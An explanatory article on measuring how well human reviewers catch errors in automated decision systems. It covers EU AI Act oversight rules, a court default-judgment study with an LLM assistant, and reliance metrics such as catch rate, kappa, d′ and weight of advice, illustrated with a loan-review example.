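# Measuring Human Oversight with Simulated Review Tasks

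## What a simulated oversight task consists of

A simulated oversight task is an experiment in which people review an automated system's outputs on prepared cases, such as loan applications, X-rays or court filings. The experimenter knows which outputs are wrong, and the reviews have no real consequences for the people in the cases. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects each output, and the experimenter counts how many wrong outputs the reviewer accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. These counts matter because laws and company policies increasingly rely on human reviewers to stop a machine's mistakes, and a reviewer's job description is not evidence that they do.

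Software is now used in decisions about benefits, loans, recruitment and medical diagnosis, and some of its outputs are wrong or unfair to particular groups. A person who can step in before an output takes effect seems like a natural safeguard. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that lawmakers and scholars expect such a person to make the system safer and more accurate, to keep its decisions legitimate and someone accountable for them, and to give the public grounds for trusting the technology. People tend to trust a system more when they hear that a human oversees it, but that trust is misplaced if the human catches nothing. Laux also reports that Ben Green, who surveyed oversight policies and the relevant research, concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them.

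*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, who then end up supervising them. The paper does not treat the case as hopeless, since operators have sometimes caught automated errors, but it describes the research record as mixed.

Records from real work seldom show whether human oversight is working. The European Union briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could produce that figure by examining every case and finding the algorithm nearly always right, or by never examining anything. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing which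 recommendations were wrong. Hardly anyone knows this in police work, but a simulated task provides the information.

### Article 14 and the testing of compliance

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, among them systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires a design that lets people effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider (the firm that develops the system) must deliver it in such a way that the people in charge can

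- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a stop button or something similar.

For certain systems that identify people, two competent persons must also confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it, subject to some exceptions.

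Article 14 covers what the overseer must be able to do, but it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Laux criticized the Commission's draft for giving little information on what makes oversight effective, and the adopted text has the same gap.

As of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Its recitals refer to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law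 Review notes in its account of the change that Annex III includes credit assessment, so a lender has until December 2027.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect the methods for checking compliance to fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. This kind of audit costs little, but every item can be true even if the overseer misses every error.

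In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately. The test is a simulated oversight task if the researchers prepare the cases beforehand. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests need people trained in experimental methods, that the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that it is unclear how often a firm would have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining methods, for instance by using a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always justify its choice in hindsight.

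Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what the system does, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. These conditions seem to strengthen the case for testing. An inspector can confirm much of the first by looking at the stop button and trying it, but can only find out whether a loan officer knows enough to recognise a wrong verdict by giving the officer some wrong verdicts to review.

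*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A simulation can't measure this directly, because nobody is harmed in it, with or without a reviewer. The experimenter therefore counts detected errors as a proxy and has to argue separately that detecting them would have prevented harm.

### The parts of the task

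Suppose a lender wants to know how well its staff review the outputs of a credit-scoring system. It needs a set of cases, which are application files with the incomes, debts and documents that a loan officer would normally see. Each file comes with an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". The outputs can all come from the real system, mistakes included, or the experimenter can add some wrong ones (planted errors) to guarantee that there are mistakes to catch. The reviewer reads the file and the output and gives a response.

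To score the response, the experimenter needs a ground truth, the answer used to judge whether the system and the reviewer are right. This is often the hardest part to get. Experts can establish it by applying written rules to each file and voting where they disagree. Later events can also provide it, but they work poorly for loans because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Some duties may have no clear ground truth. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A task can still test whether reviewers apply one stated definition of fairness, but not whether they are fair.

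Payment, which may be a flat sum or depend on the score, gives the reviewer a reason to try. The score summarizes the responses in one or a few numbers. An obvious measure is accuracy, the share of final answers that match the ground truth. Another is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the system's output. The VioGén auditors could report the agreement rate because it doesn't require ground truth.

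The output format is how the system's result appears, whether as a verdict, a probability or a category. The response format is how the reviewer must answer, which may well differ. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital tool that analyses head scans and gives a probability of bleeding, while the clinician has to arrive at a diagnosis. Similarly, the lender's system might display "62% likely to repay" when the loan officer must answer "approve" or "refuse". The officer's answer can't be counted as agreement or disagreement with the system until somebody decides which answer corresponds to 62%.

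Tasks also differ in when the reviewer sees the output. In a one-stage design, the file and the output appear together and the reviewer answers once. In a two-stage design, the reviewer first answers using only the file, then sees the output and answers again. The two-stage design yields more information because the experimenter can see whether reviewers change their answers and whether the new answers are better. With one stage, the experimenter cannot tell whether a reviewer who accepts the output deferred to the system or would have reached the same answer unaided.

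Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's may change how they treat the system's answer. The European Union's briefing recommends that auditors consider this order of work because it can reduce automation bias, and gives the example of radiology, where some workflows encourage clinicians to make an initial judgment before the system's recommendation appears. If it does reduce that bias, a two-stage task will make reviewers look more independent than they are in an office where the verdict is on the screen from the start. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the same files, without outputs, to a separate group. Because the two groups contain different people, the comparison shows what reviewers do on average, but not what any one of them would have done alone.

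The choice of design matters for studying automation bias, which is hard to observe. Sterz and colleagues adopt an older definition, on which people use the automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Because this is a mental process, experimenters can only count over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, which is not the same thing. A loan officer who searches a file carefully but misses a forged payslip has accepted a wrong output without automation bias. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends shows automation bias even when the system is right, but those cases don't count as over-reliance. The opposite error, under-reliance, is the rejection of correct outputs. According to Laux, experiments have found people doing both, though researchers still dispute the evidence.

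### A worked specimen: reviewing default judgments

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran a task with all of these parts. A default judgment is a court's ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not answered the claim. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the last people who might notice a defective claim. Staff have an average of about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that called for an amended filing.

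The experiment used 168 of those cases, each with about 55 pages of documents. Law students working as research assistants produced the ground truth, following guidelines that the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. Three assistants annotated each case independently, and the majority answer became the ground truth. Agreement between annotators before the majority vote ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement, so the ground truth probably contains some errors.

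The system under review, the Default Assistant, uses a large language model to search the filings. For each part of seven legal requirements, it gives a verdict of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations linked to their source pages. Nobody planted errors in the output, so the wrong outputs were the assistant's own.

The reviewers were 66 law students who attended a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which the team had designed with one of the court's attorneys. The researchers then randomly split the students into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same files, list of requirements and countdown clock, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations. Each student reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, with at most 10 minutes per case, and answered "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" on every part of every requirement. A requirement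 failed if any part of it failed. Students also rated their confidence in each requirement from 0 to 100, so their responses were more detailed than the assistant's on-screen verdict. They received a $100 gift card and dinner. This was a one-stage design with a comparison group, in which the students who had the assistant saw its verdict before recording any answer.

With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the same gain as a proportion of the starting level. Review time fell by 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%. Confidence rose by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The analysis covers 408 case reviews, 204 in each condition. Sixty-six people reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792, and the paper does not explain the difference.

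Worledge and colleagues also scored the assistant working without a human, which makes the results more useful for studying oversight. The table shows the share of correct decisions on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
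| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The headline result compares students working alone with students who had the assistant, which shows whether the software helps people. To evaluate oversight, we also need to know whether people improve on the software, which means comparing the last two columns. Students with the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points lower on the seventh. The researchers caution that they have not shown this advantage to be statistically significant. On these figures, a court that cared only about accuracy would have lost very little by using the assistant alone.

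Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Yet averaged over the seven requirements, the students working with the assistant were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 7% for the assistant alone. A large part of the students' errors must therefore have come from overruling correct recommendations. They introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected, and an accuracy figure alone would not have shown this.

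The researchers also found over-reliance. Among the wrong recommendations, they looked for cases where an assisted student had accepted the mistake while an unassisted student had judged the requirement correctly. They regard this as the most damaging form of automation bias, since the system leads people to get wrong what they can judge correctly without it. They found a few such cases per requirement, but more cases in which a correct recommendation led a student to the right judgment.

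In this study, the assistant's output can be correct even when the filing is defective. If the assistant flags a real defect, a student who rejects the filing is agreeing with the assistant. The students' detection of inconsistent requests rose from 61% to 94% of 18 defective cases. These percentages are shares of defective cases, whereas a catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects. Most of the rise may reflect students accepting good advice.

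Defects were also scarce. Two of the requirements, the proof of agreement and the sworn declaration, had no defects in the cases the students saw, so a student who marked every filing "Satisfied" would have scored 100% on them. When a student ran out of time, the website filled in "Satisfied" for any remaining answers, which was usually correct because most requirements were satisfied. If this distorted the comparison, it probably inflated the scores of the slower group, which worked without the assistant.

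The students had two and a half times as long per case as court staff, and an explicit checklist that the court's standard procedure lacks. Even without the assistant, they were stricter than the court, which had rejected none of 92 sampled requests even though six of them had defects that ruled out a judgment. Worledge and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and plan a year-long study in the court itself.

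### The loan example

The default-judgment study is too complicated to show how the measures behave, so here is an invented example with round numbers. A lender's system gives a verdict, "approve" or "refuse", on each of 100 loan applications. According to the ground truth, 80 verdicts are correct and 20 are wrong. Two reviewers, A and B, each go through all 100 applications and accept or reject every verdict.

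| | 80 correct verdicts | 20 wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 72 | 14 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 8 | 6 |
| Reviewer B accepts | 78 | 8 |
| Reviewer B rejects | 2 | 12 |

"Correct" describes the verdict, not the applicant, so the 80 correct verdicts include justified refusals. Because there are only two possible verdicts, rejecting one means choosing the other, and the reviewer's answer is right only if the rejected verdict was wrong. One verdict in five is wrong here, far more than the Default Assistant's rate of about 7%. At that rate, the lender would need nearly 300 files to collect 20 natural errors, which is one reason experimenters plant errors.

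## Measuring agreement with a verdict

Reviewers A and B in the loan example both accept 86 of the system's 100 verdicts (72 + 14 for A, 78 + 8 for B). Their other rates, calculated from the same counts, differ a lot, but a lender that tracked only the agreement rate would think them equally good.

| Measure | How to compute it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | accepted verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 86% | 86% |
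| Final accuracy | (correct verdicts accepted + wrong verdicts rejected) ÷ all verdicts | 78% | 90% |
| Catch rate | wrong verdicts rejected ÷ all wrong verdicts | 30% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | correct verdicts rejected ÷ all correct verdicts | 10% | 2.5% |

Both reviewers reject 14 verdicts. Six of A's rejections fall on wrong verdicts and eight on correct ones, so A introduces more mistakes than A removes. For B the split is twelve to two. The agreement rate fixes how many verdicts a reviewer rejects and leaves open which ones. With 14 rejections, final accuracy could be anything from 66%, if all of them fell on correct verdicts, to 94%, if all of them fell on wrong ones. (A would have scored 80% by accepting everything.)

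*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) sorts cases into the same four cells. It uses "overtrust" for agreeing with a wrong output (over-reliance here) and "undertrust" for disagreeing with a correct one (under-reliance here). A percentage means little without its denominator. A's 14 accepted errors are 14% of all cases but 70% of the wrong verdicts. When the system is usually right, the first figure will be low even if the reviewer is careless.

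### Agreement by chance

Two reviewers can agree often by chance. Suppose each independently approves 95% of applications at random, without reading them. On average, they will both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the applications and both refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each party gives each verdict, then

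κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two people above agreed on 94% of cases, kappa would be only 0.37.

To compute kappa for the loan example, we need to know how many verdicts were approvals. Say the system approves 50 applications and refuses 50, and the reviewer overturns seven of each. The reviewer then also approves 50, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.72. If the system instead approves 90 applications and refuses 10, and the reviewer again overturns seven of each, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.22, although the agreement rate is still 86%.

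Kappa doesn't distinguish A from B, because it doesn't use the ground truth. If A's and B's rejections fall equally on approvals and refusals, the two reviewers have the same kappa as well as the same agreement rate. A high kappa between reviewer and system isn't a sign of good oversight either, since a reviewer who copies every verdict scores a perfect 1.

Kappa is more useful for people who answer independently, such as the annotators who establish the ground truth. Those in the default-judgment study agreed at least 88% of the time, but most filings satisfied most requirements. Without knowing how often each annotator answered "Satisfied", it is hard to tell how much of that agreement reflects careful reading. When one answer dominates, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, and if both people give that answer in every case, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It is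 safer to report the raw agreement and the share of each verdict alongside kappa.

### When the reviewer answers first

A two-stage design also lets the experimenter measure how often the system changes the reviewer's mind. The simplest measure is the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the number of decisions the reviewer switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed.

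Suppose the lender repeats the task in two stages and A and B end up with the same final counts as before. Neither changes an answer that already matched the system's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from a correct verdict | 20 | 15 |
| of these, switched to the verdict | 12 | 13 |
| First answer differed from a wrong verdict | 10 | 15 |
| of these, kept the first answer | 6 | 12 |

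A and B each disagreed with the system 30 times and switched 16 times. A switched to a correct verdict 12 times and a wrong one 4 times, while B switched to a correct verdict 13 times and a wrong one 3 times. Both have a switch rate of 53%, so the lender still can't tell them apart.

The fix is to split the disagreements by who was right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two conditional measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains how to count each case. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the reviewer adopted the system's advice, out of those where the reviewer was wrong at first and the system was right. It is 60% for A (12 of 20) and 87% for B (13 of 15). Relative self-reliance is the share in which the reviewer rejected the system's advice, out of those where the reviewer was right at first and the system was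 wrong. It is 60% for A (6 of 10) and 80% for B (12 of 15).

A resists wrong advice 60% of the time but has a catch rate of only 30%, because ten of the wrong verdicts matched A's own first answer. Relative self-reliance excludes these ten because there was no disagreement to resolve, but a wrongly refused applicant is no better off when the loan officer and the software make the same mistake. The two-stage design divides A's 14 missed errors into ten that A never noticed and four where A first answered correctly and then switched to the wrong verdict. Encouraging A to stand firm could therefore recover at most four of the 14.

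In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) computed these conditional rates across ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the system disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept their correct first answer in 80% of cases. People mostly kept their own answer whether the system was right or wrong, which helped them when they happened to be right. The 80% figure alone is therefore not good evidence of judgment.

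### Which measures researchers use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) surveys how experiments measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. It covers 22 peer-reviewed studies, all published since 2020, selected from 729 search results.

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
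| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 7 or 8 |
| Accuracy where reviewer and system first disagreed | 5 |

(The survey's text gives eight studies for the switch rate, but its list contains seven.) Twenty of the 22 studies used a two-stage design, at least in part. The survey left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those three measures are probably more common in the wider field than in the table. Over-reliance appears more often than under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers somewhat neglect under-reliance.

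The survey found little agreement on definitions. Ten studies judged reliance by final decisions alone, and ten used the conditional measures. The other two took what the survey calls the "dominance view", which sorts every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

Papers can use the same name for different measures. The survey's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For A that is 4 of 30, or 13%. Dividing accepted errors by all wrong verdicts instead gives 70%. Both definitions are defensible, because the first measures how often A gave up a correct answer when the system disagreed and the second measures how often A accepted a wrong verdict. But 13% from a paper using the first can't be compared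 with 70% from a paper using the second.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The survey's list does not include d′ or c, the two measures of signal detection theory. The theory grew out of research on how people detect faint signals among noise, such as a blip on a radar screen. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to human oversight, with the system's errors as the signal.

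The theory assumes that every verdict gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. This impression varies among both correct and wrong verdicts, since some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The theory represents each group as a bell curve along a scale of suspicion, with the curve for wrong verdicts further toward the suspicious end. The reviewer draws a line on the scale and rejects every verdict beyond it. The catch rate is the share of the area under the wrong-verdict curve that lies beyond the line, and the false rejection rate is the same share for the correct-verdict curve.

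Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the catch rate and F for the false rejection rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. For the two loan officers,

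A: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 0.76, and c = −½ (−0.52 − 1.28) ≈ 0.90

B: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.025) = 0.25 + 1.96 ≈ 2.21, and c = −½ (0.25 − 1.96) ≈ 0.85

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects wrong and correct verdicts equally often, so a rejection gives no information about whether the verdict is wrong. A positive c means the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence before rejecting, and a negative c means the reviewer rejects readily. A and B have nearly the same c. They differ because B can easily tell wrong verdicts from correct ones, which A can barely do.

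Papers differ in what they count as a hit, so the definition is worth checking before comparing values. Here a hit is the rejection of a wrong output, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where the reviewers are language models. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in their paper means reluctance to take advice.

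The formulas also don't work when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false rejections, and 1 to the number of cases behind each. A reviewer who caught all 20 wrong verdicts would then have a catch rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%. More fundamentally, the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and experimenters can't test that assumption with only one catch rate and one false rejection rate. They could test it by collecting confidence ratings, which amount to several lines drawn by the same reviewer.

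### An experiment with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment where the distinction changes the conclusion. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, to judge whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts established the ground truth. The advice came from a multi-modal system that used both photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the system's verdict was right on 75% of them.

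Each participant judged 16 listings in a one-stage design. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. A second also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its explanation. The researchers expected the extra detail to help people decide when to trust the system.

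The last two columns of the table follow from the group's catch rate and false rejection rate by the formulas above.

| What participants saw | Agreement | Accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 65% | 62% | 44% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Three verdicts | 70% | 63% | 36% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 69% | 64% | 40% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
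| Three verdicts, explained | 74% | 67% | 35% | 23% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The richest display produced the highest accuracy, by five percentage points. But people who saw it caught fewer of the system's errors than people who saw only the verdict. They were right more often because they followed the system more often, and the system was right three times out of four. Across the four groups, d′ stayed low and changed little, while c nearly doubled. If the system had been wrong most of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

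The three-verdict display lowered the catch rate only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion, from 37.5% to 25%. Participants apparently took the match between the separate verdicts as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the system to be right on 75% of listings whether its parts agreed or not, so a match did not make the system more likely to be right. When the parts disagreed, the catch rate was almost the same without the display (46%) as with it (47%).

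The evidence is weaker on catching errors than on following advice, because only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool had wrong advice and a participant saw about four of them. Across the four groups, the rise in following correct advice is statistically clear, but the fall in overriding wrong advice could be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a small gain in sensitivity. Still, a display that made errors much easier to see should have raised the catch rate, and the rate was lower in every group that saw more than the verdict alone.

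### What to change in a review process

Suppose the lender wants A to catch more errors and tells A to be stricter. In the model, this moves the line but not the curves. With c at 0, A would catch about 13 of the 20 wrong verdicts instead of 6, but would also reject about 28 of the 80 correct ones instead of 8. Given the same instruction, B would catch about 17 wrong verdicts and reject about 11 correct ones. That may be acceptable for B, but A would be close to rejecting verdicts at random, so the lender should work on improving A's d′ first.

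A low d′ means that the signs of an error don't reach the reviewer, or that the reviewer doesn't recognise them. Gaube and colleagues separate the two. The cues have to be accessible, observable and available in time, and the reviewer has to be able to notice them and tell them apart, which poor training, attention or motivation can prevent. If the file that A sees omits the applicant's payslips, training won't help A spot a wrong income figure. Training might help if the file includes the payslips but A doesn't know what a forged one looks like.

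A poor criterion calls for different changes, and it takes some arithmetic to know whether a criterion is poor. The best place for the line depends on how common errors are, what each kind of mistake costs and how sensitive the reviewer is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out in its appendix. In the simplest case, where only mistakes carry a cost,

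best c = (1/d′) × ln [(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)]

The lender's system gives four correct verdicts for each wrong one. If a missed error and a false rejection are equally harmful, the best c for B is 0.63, a little below the actual 0.85. The best c for A is 1.83, which would mean rejecting only two or three verdicts in a hundred, because a reviewer who can barely tell wrong verdicts from right ones does the least harm by rejecting very few. If a missed error is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the best c is 0 for both reviewers.

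Instructions, payment and screen design can all shift a reviewer's criterion, sometimes unintentionally. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without AI help. A hit in their study is a theme correctly found, so c measures readiness to say that a theme is present, not readiness to reject the system's answer. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without help (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34), though the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or d′. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without help. They also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. The test phase had only ten puzzles, so individual estimates of d′ must have been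 noisy, and the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

A second opinion can make people rely less on an AI system's verdict. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran two experiments, with 944 participants in total, in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI system's help. Some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. In a third experiment, people could request the second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the system. This finding is weaker than the first two because people who request a second opinion may differ from people who don't.

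When sensitivity is low and hard to raise, a lender could stop asking reviewers to judge the verdict. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the system each decide the case independently. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the system's answer decides. The researchers simulated this arrangement with the unaided answers in their ten datasets, and it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the system's advice. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

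The gain came entirely from cases where the system was right. When the system was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. The second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead the system tend to mislead people too. A lender that wants the fewest mistakes overall might adopt the arrangement, but one that hired reviewers to catch the system's errors would catch fewer of them.

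## Measuring agreement with a probability

When a system gives a probability instead of a verdict such as "refuse", a reviewer can partly agree with it. If the system puts a borrower's chance of default at 70%, a loan officer who answers 60% agrees with it more than one who answers 5%, but an agreement rate that counts only exact matches would score both as disagreement. Experimenters therefore measure the gap between the reviewer's estimate and the system's, or how far the reviewer moved toward the system's estimate.

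### Weight of advice

The lender from the earlier example keeps the two-stage design but now shows probabilities of default instead of verdicts. A and B both first estimate one applicant's risk at 30%. The system then displays 70%. A raises their estimate to 60%, and B raises theirs to 45%.

The usual measure of such a move is the weight of advice, the share of the initial distance that the reviewer covers:

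weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

A: (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75

B: (45 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.375

A reviewer who keeps their first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the system's figure scores 1. Psychologists first used the measure to study how people take advice from each other. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the typical mean in that research, so people usually give their own judgment more weight than the advice.

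To compare this with the switch rate, the lender has to turn the estimates into decisions. If it refuses anyone with a risk of 50% or more, A has switched from approving to refusing and B hasn't. B then counts as unmoved in the switch rate, despite having covered more than a third of the distance. With a cut-off of 40% both have switched, and with 65% neither has. A small change can also count as a switch. A reviewer who sees an estimate of 90% and moves from 48% to 52% has switched at the 50% cut-off, with a weight of advice of about 0.1.

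So whether A and B "agreed" with the system depends on the measure. The switch rate suits a lender that only approves or refuses, since the applicant is no worse off with an estimate of 45% than with one of 30%. If the lender also uses the estimate to set an interest rate, each percentage point affects what the applicant pays, and weight of advice is more informative.

An average weight of advice can also mislead. Love and colleagues cite the psychologists Soll and Larrick, who pointed out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has a mean of 0.3 without ever compromising. When Soll and Larrick plotted the individual values, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. A lender would want to know which pattern its officers follow, because an officer who fully adopts three in ten of the recommended figures needs different training from one who moves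 every estimate slightly toward the advice.

### Where the ratio breaks down

If the reviewer's first estimate equals the system's, the formula divides by zero. This can't be fixed, because keeping one's answer and adopting the advice are then the same. Researchers normally drop these cases. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, dropped 2.33% of answers, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* dropped 0.67%. These shares are small, but they include every case where the reviewer and the system independently made the same mistake, as A did with ten verdicts in the earlier example.

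The ratio can also rise above 1 or fall below 0. If A had gone up to 80%, the weight of advice would be 1.25, and if B had gone down to 20%, it would be −0.25. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, call the first "overshooting" and the second "contradicting". Their 1,511 participants estimated the chance that two speed daters would want to meet again, before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. Some participants learned the true outcome after each final answer. This feedback raised the weight they gave to the AI's estimates, but their accuracy improved much less. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed part of this gap to feedback making people both overshoot and contradict more. An average can hide both behaviors, since 1.25 and −0.25 average to 0.5, the same result as if both people had moved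 halfway toward the advice.

When a reviewer's first estimate is close to the system's, small changes can produce large values. A reviewer who starts at 68%, sees the system's estimate of 70% and ends at 74% has a weight of advice of 3. Ending at 64% would give −2. If the reviewer started at 30% and the system's estimate were still 70%, a six-point rise would give 0.15. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break their release terms. Values ranged from −6 to 5, and 86.2% of them were between 0 and 1.

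A common remedy is to cap the values. The researchers behind *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, who asked clinicians to estimate patients' chances of surviving two weeks, set anything above 1 to 1. Capping can create patterns of its own, though. Love and colleagues had 89 people use a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and 26% of the values fell outside the range. After capping, the results showed peaks at 0 and 1, as if people had often ignored the advice or adopted it whole. Without capping, the peaks vanished. The researchers blame much of this on the difficulty of placing a slider exactly with a mouse. (In Soll and Larrick's study only 4.6% of values fell outside the range, so their peaks were probably real.)

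Love and colleagues instead suggest plotting, for each person, how far they moved against how far away the advice was, then fitting a straight line and reporting its slope. This uses every case, and a slip of the mouse near the system's figure no longer matters much. But the slope gives distant advice far more influence. If a reviewer covers 30 points of a 40-point gap in one case and none of a 4-point gap in another, the average weight of advice is 0.375, while the slope of a line fitted through the origin is 0.74.

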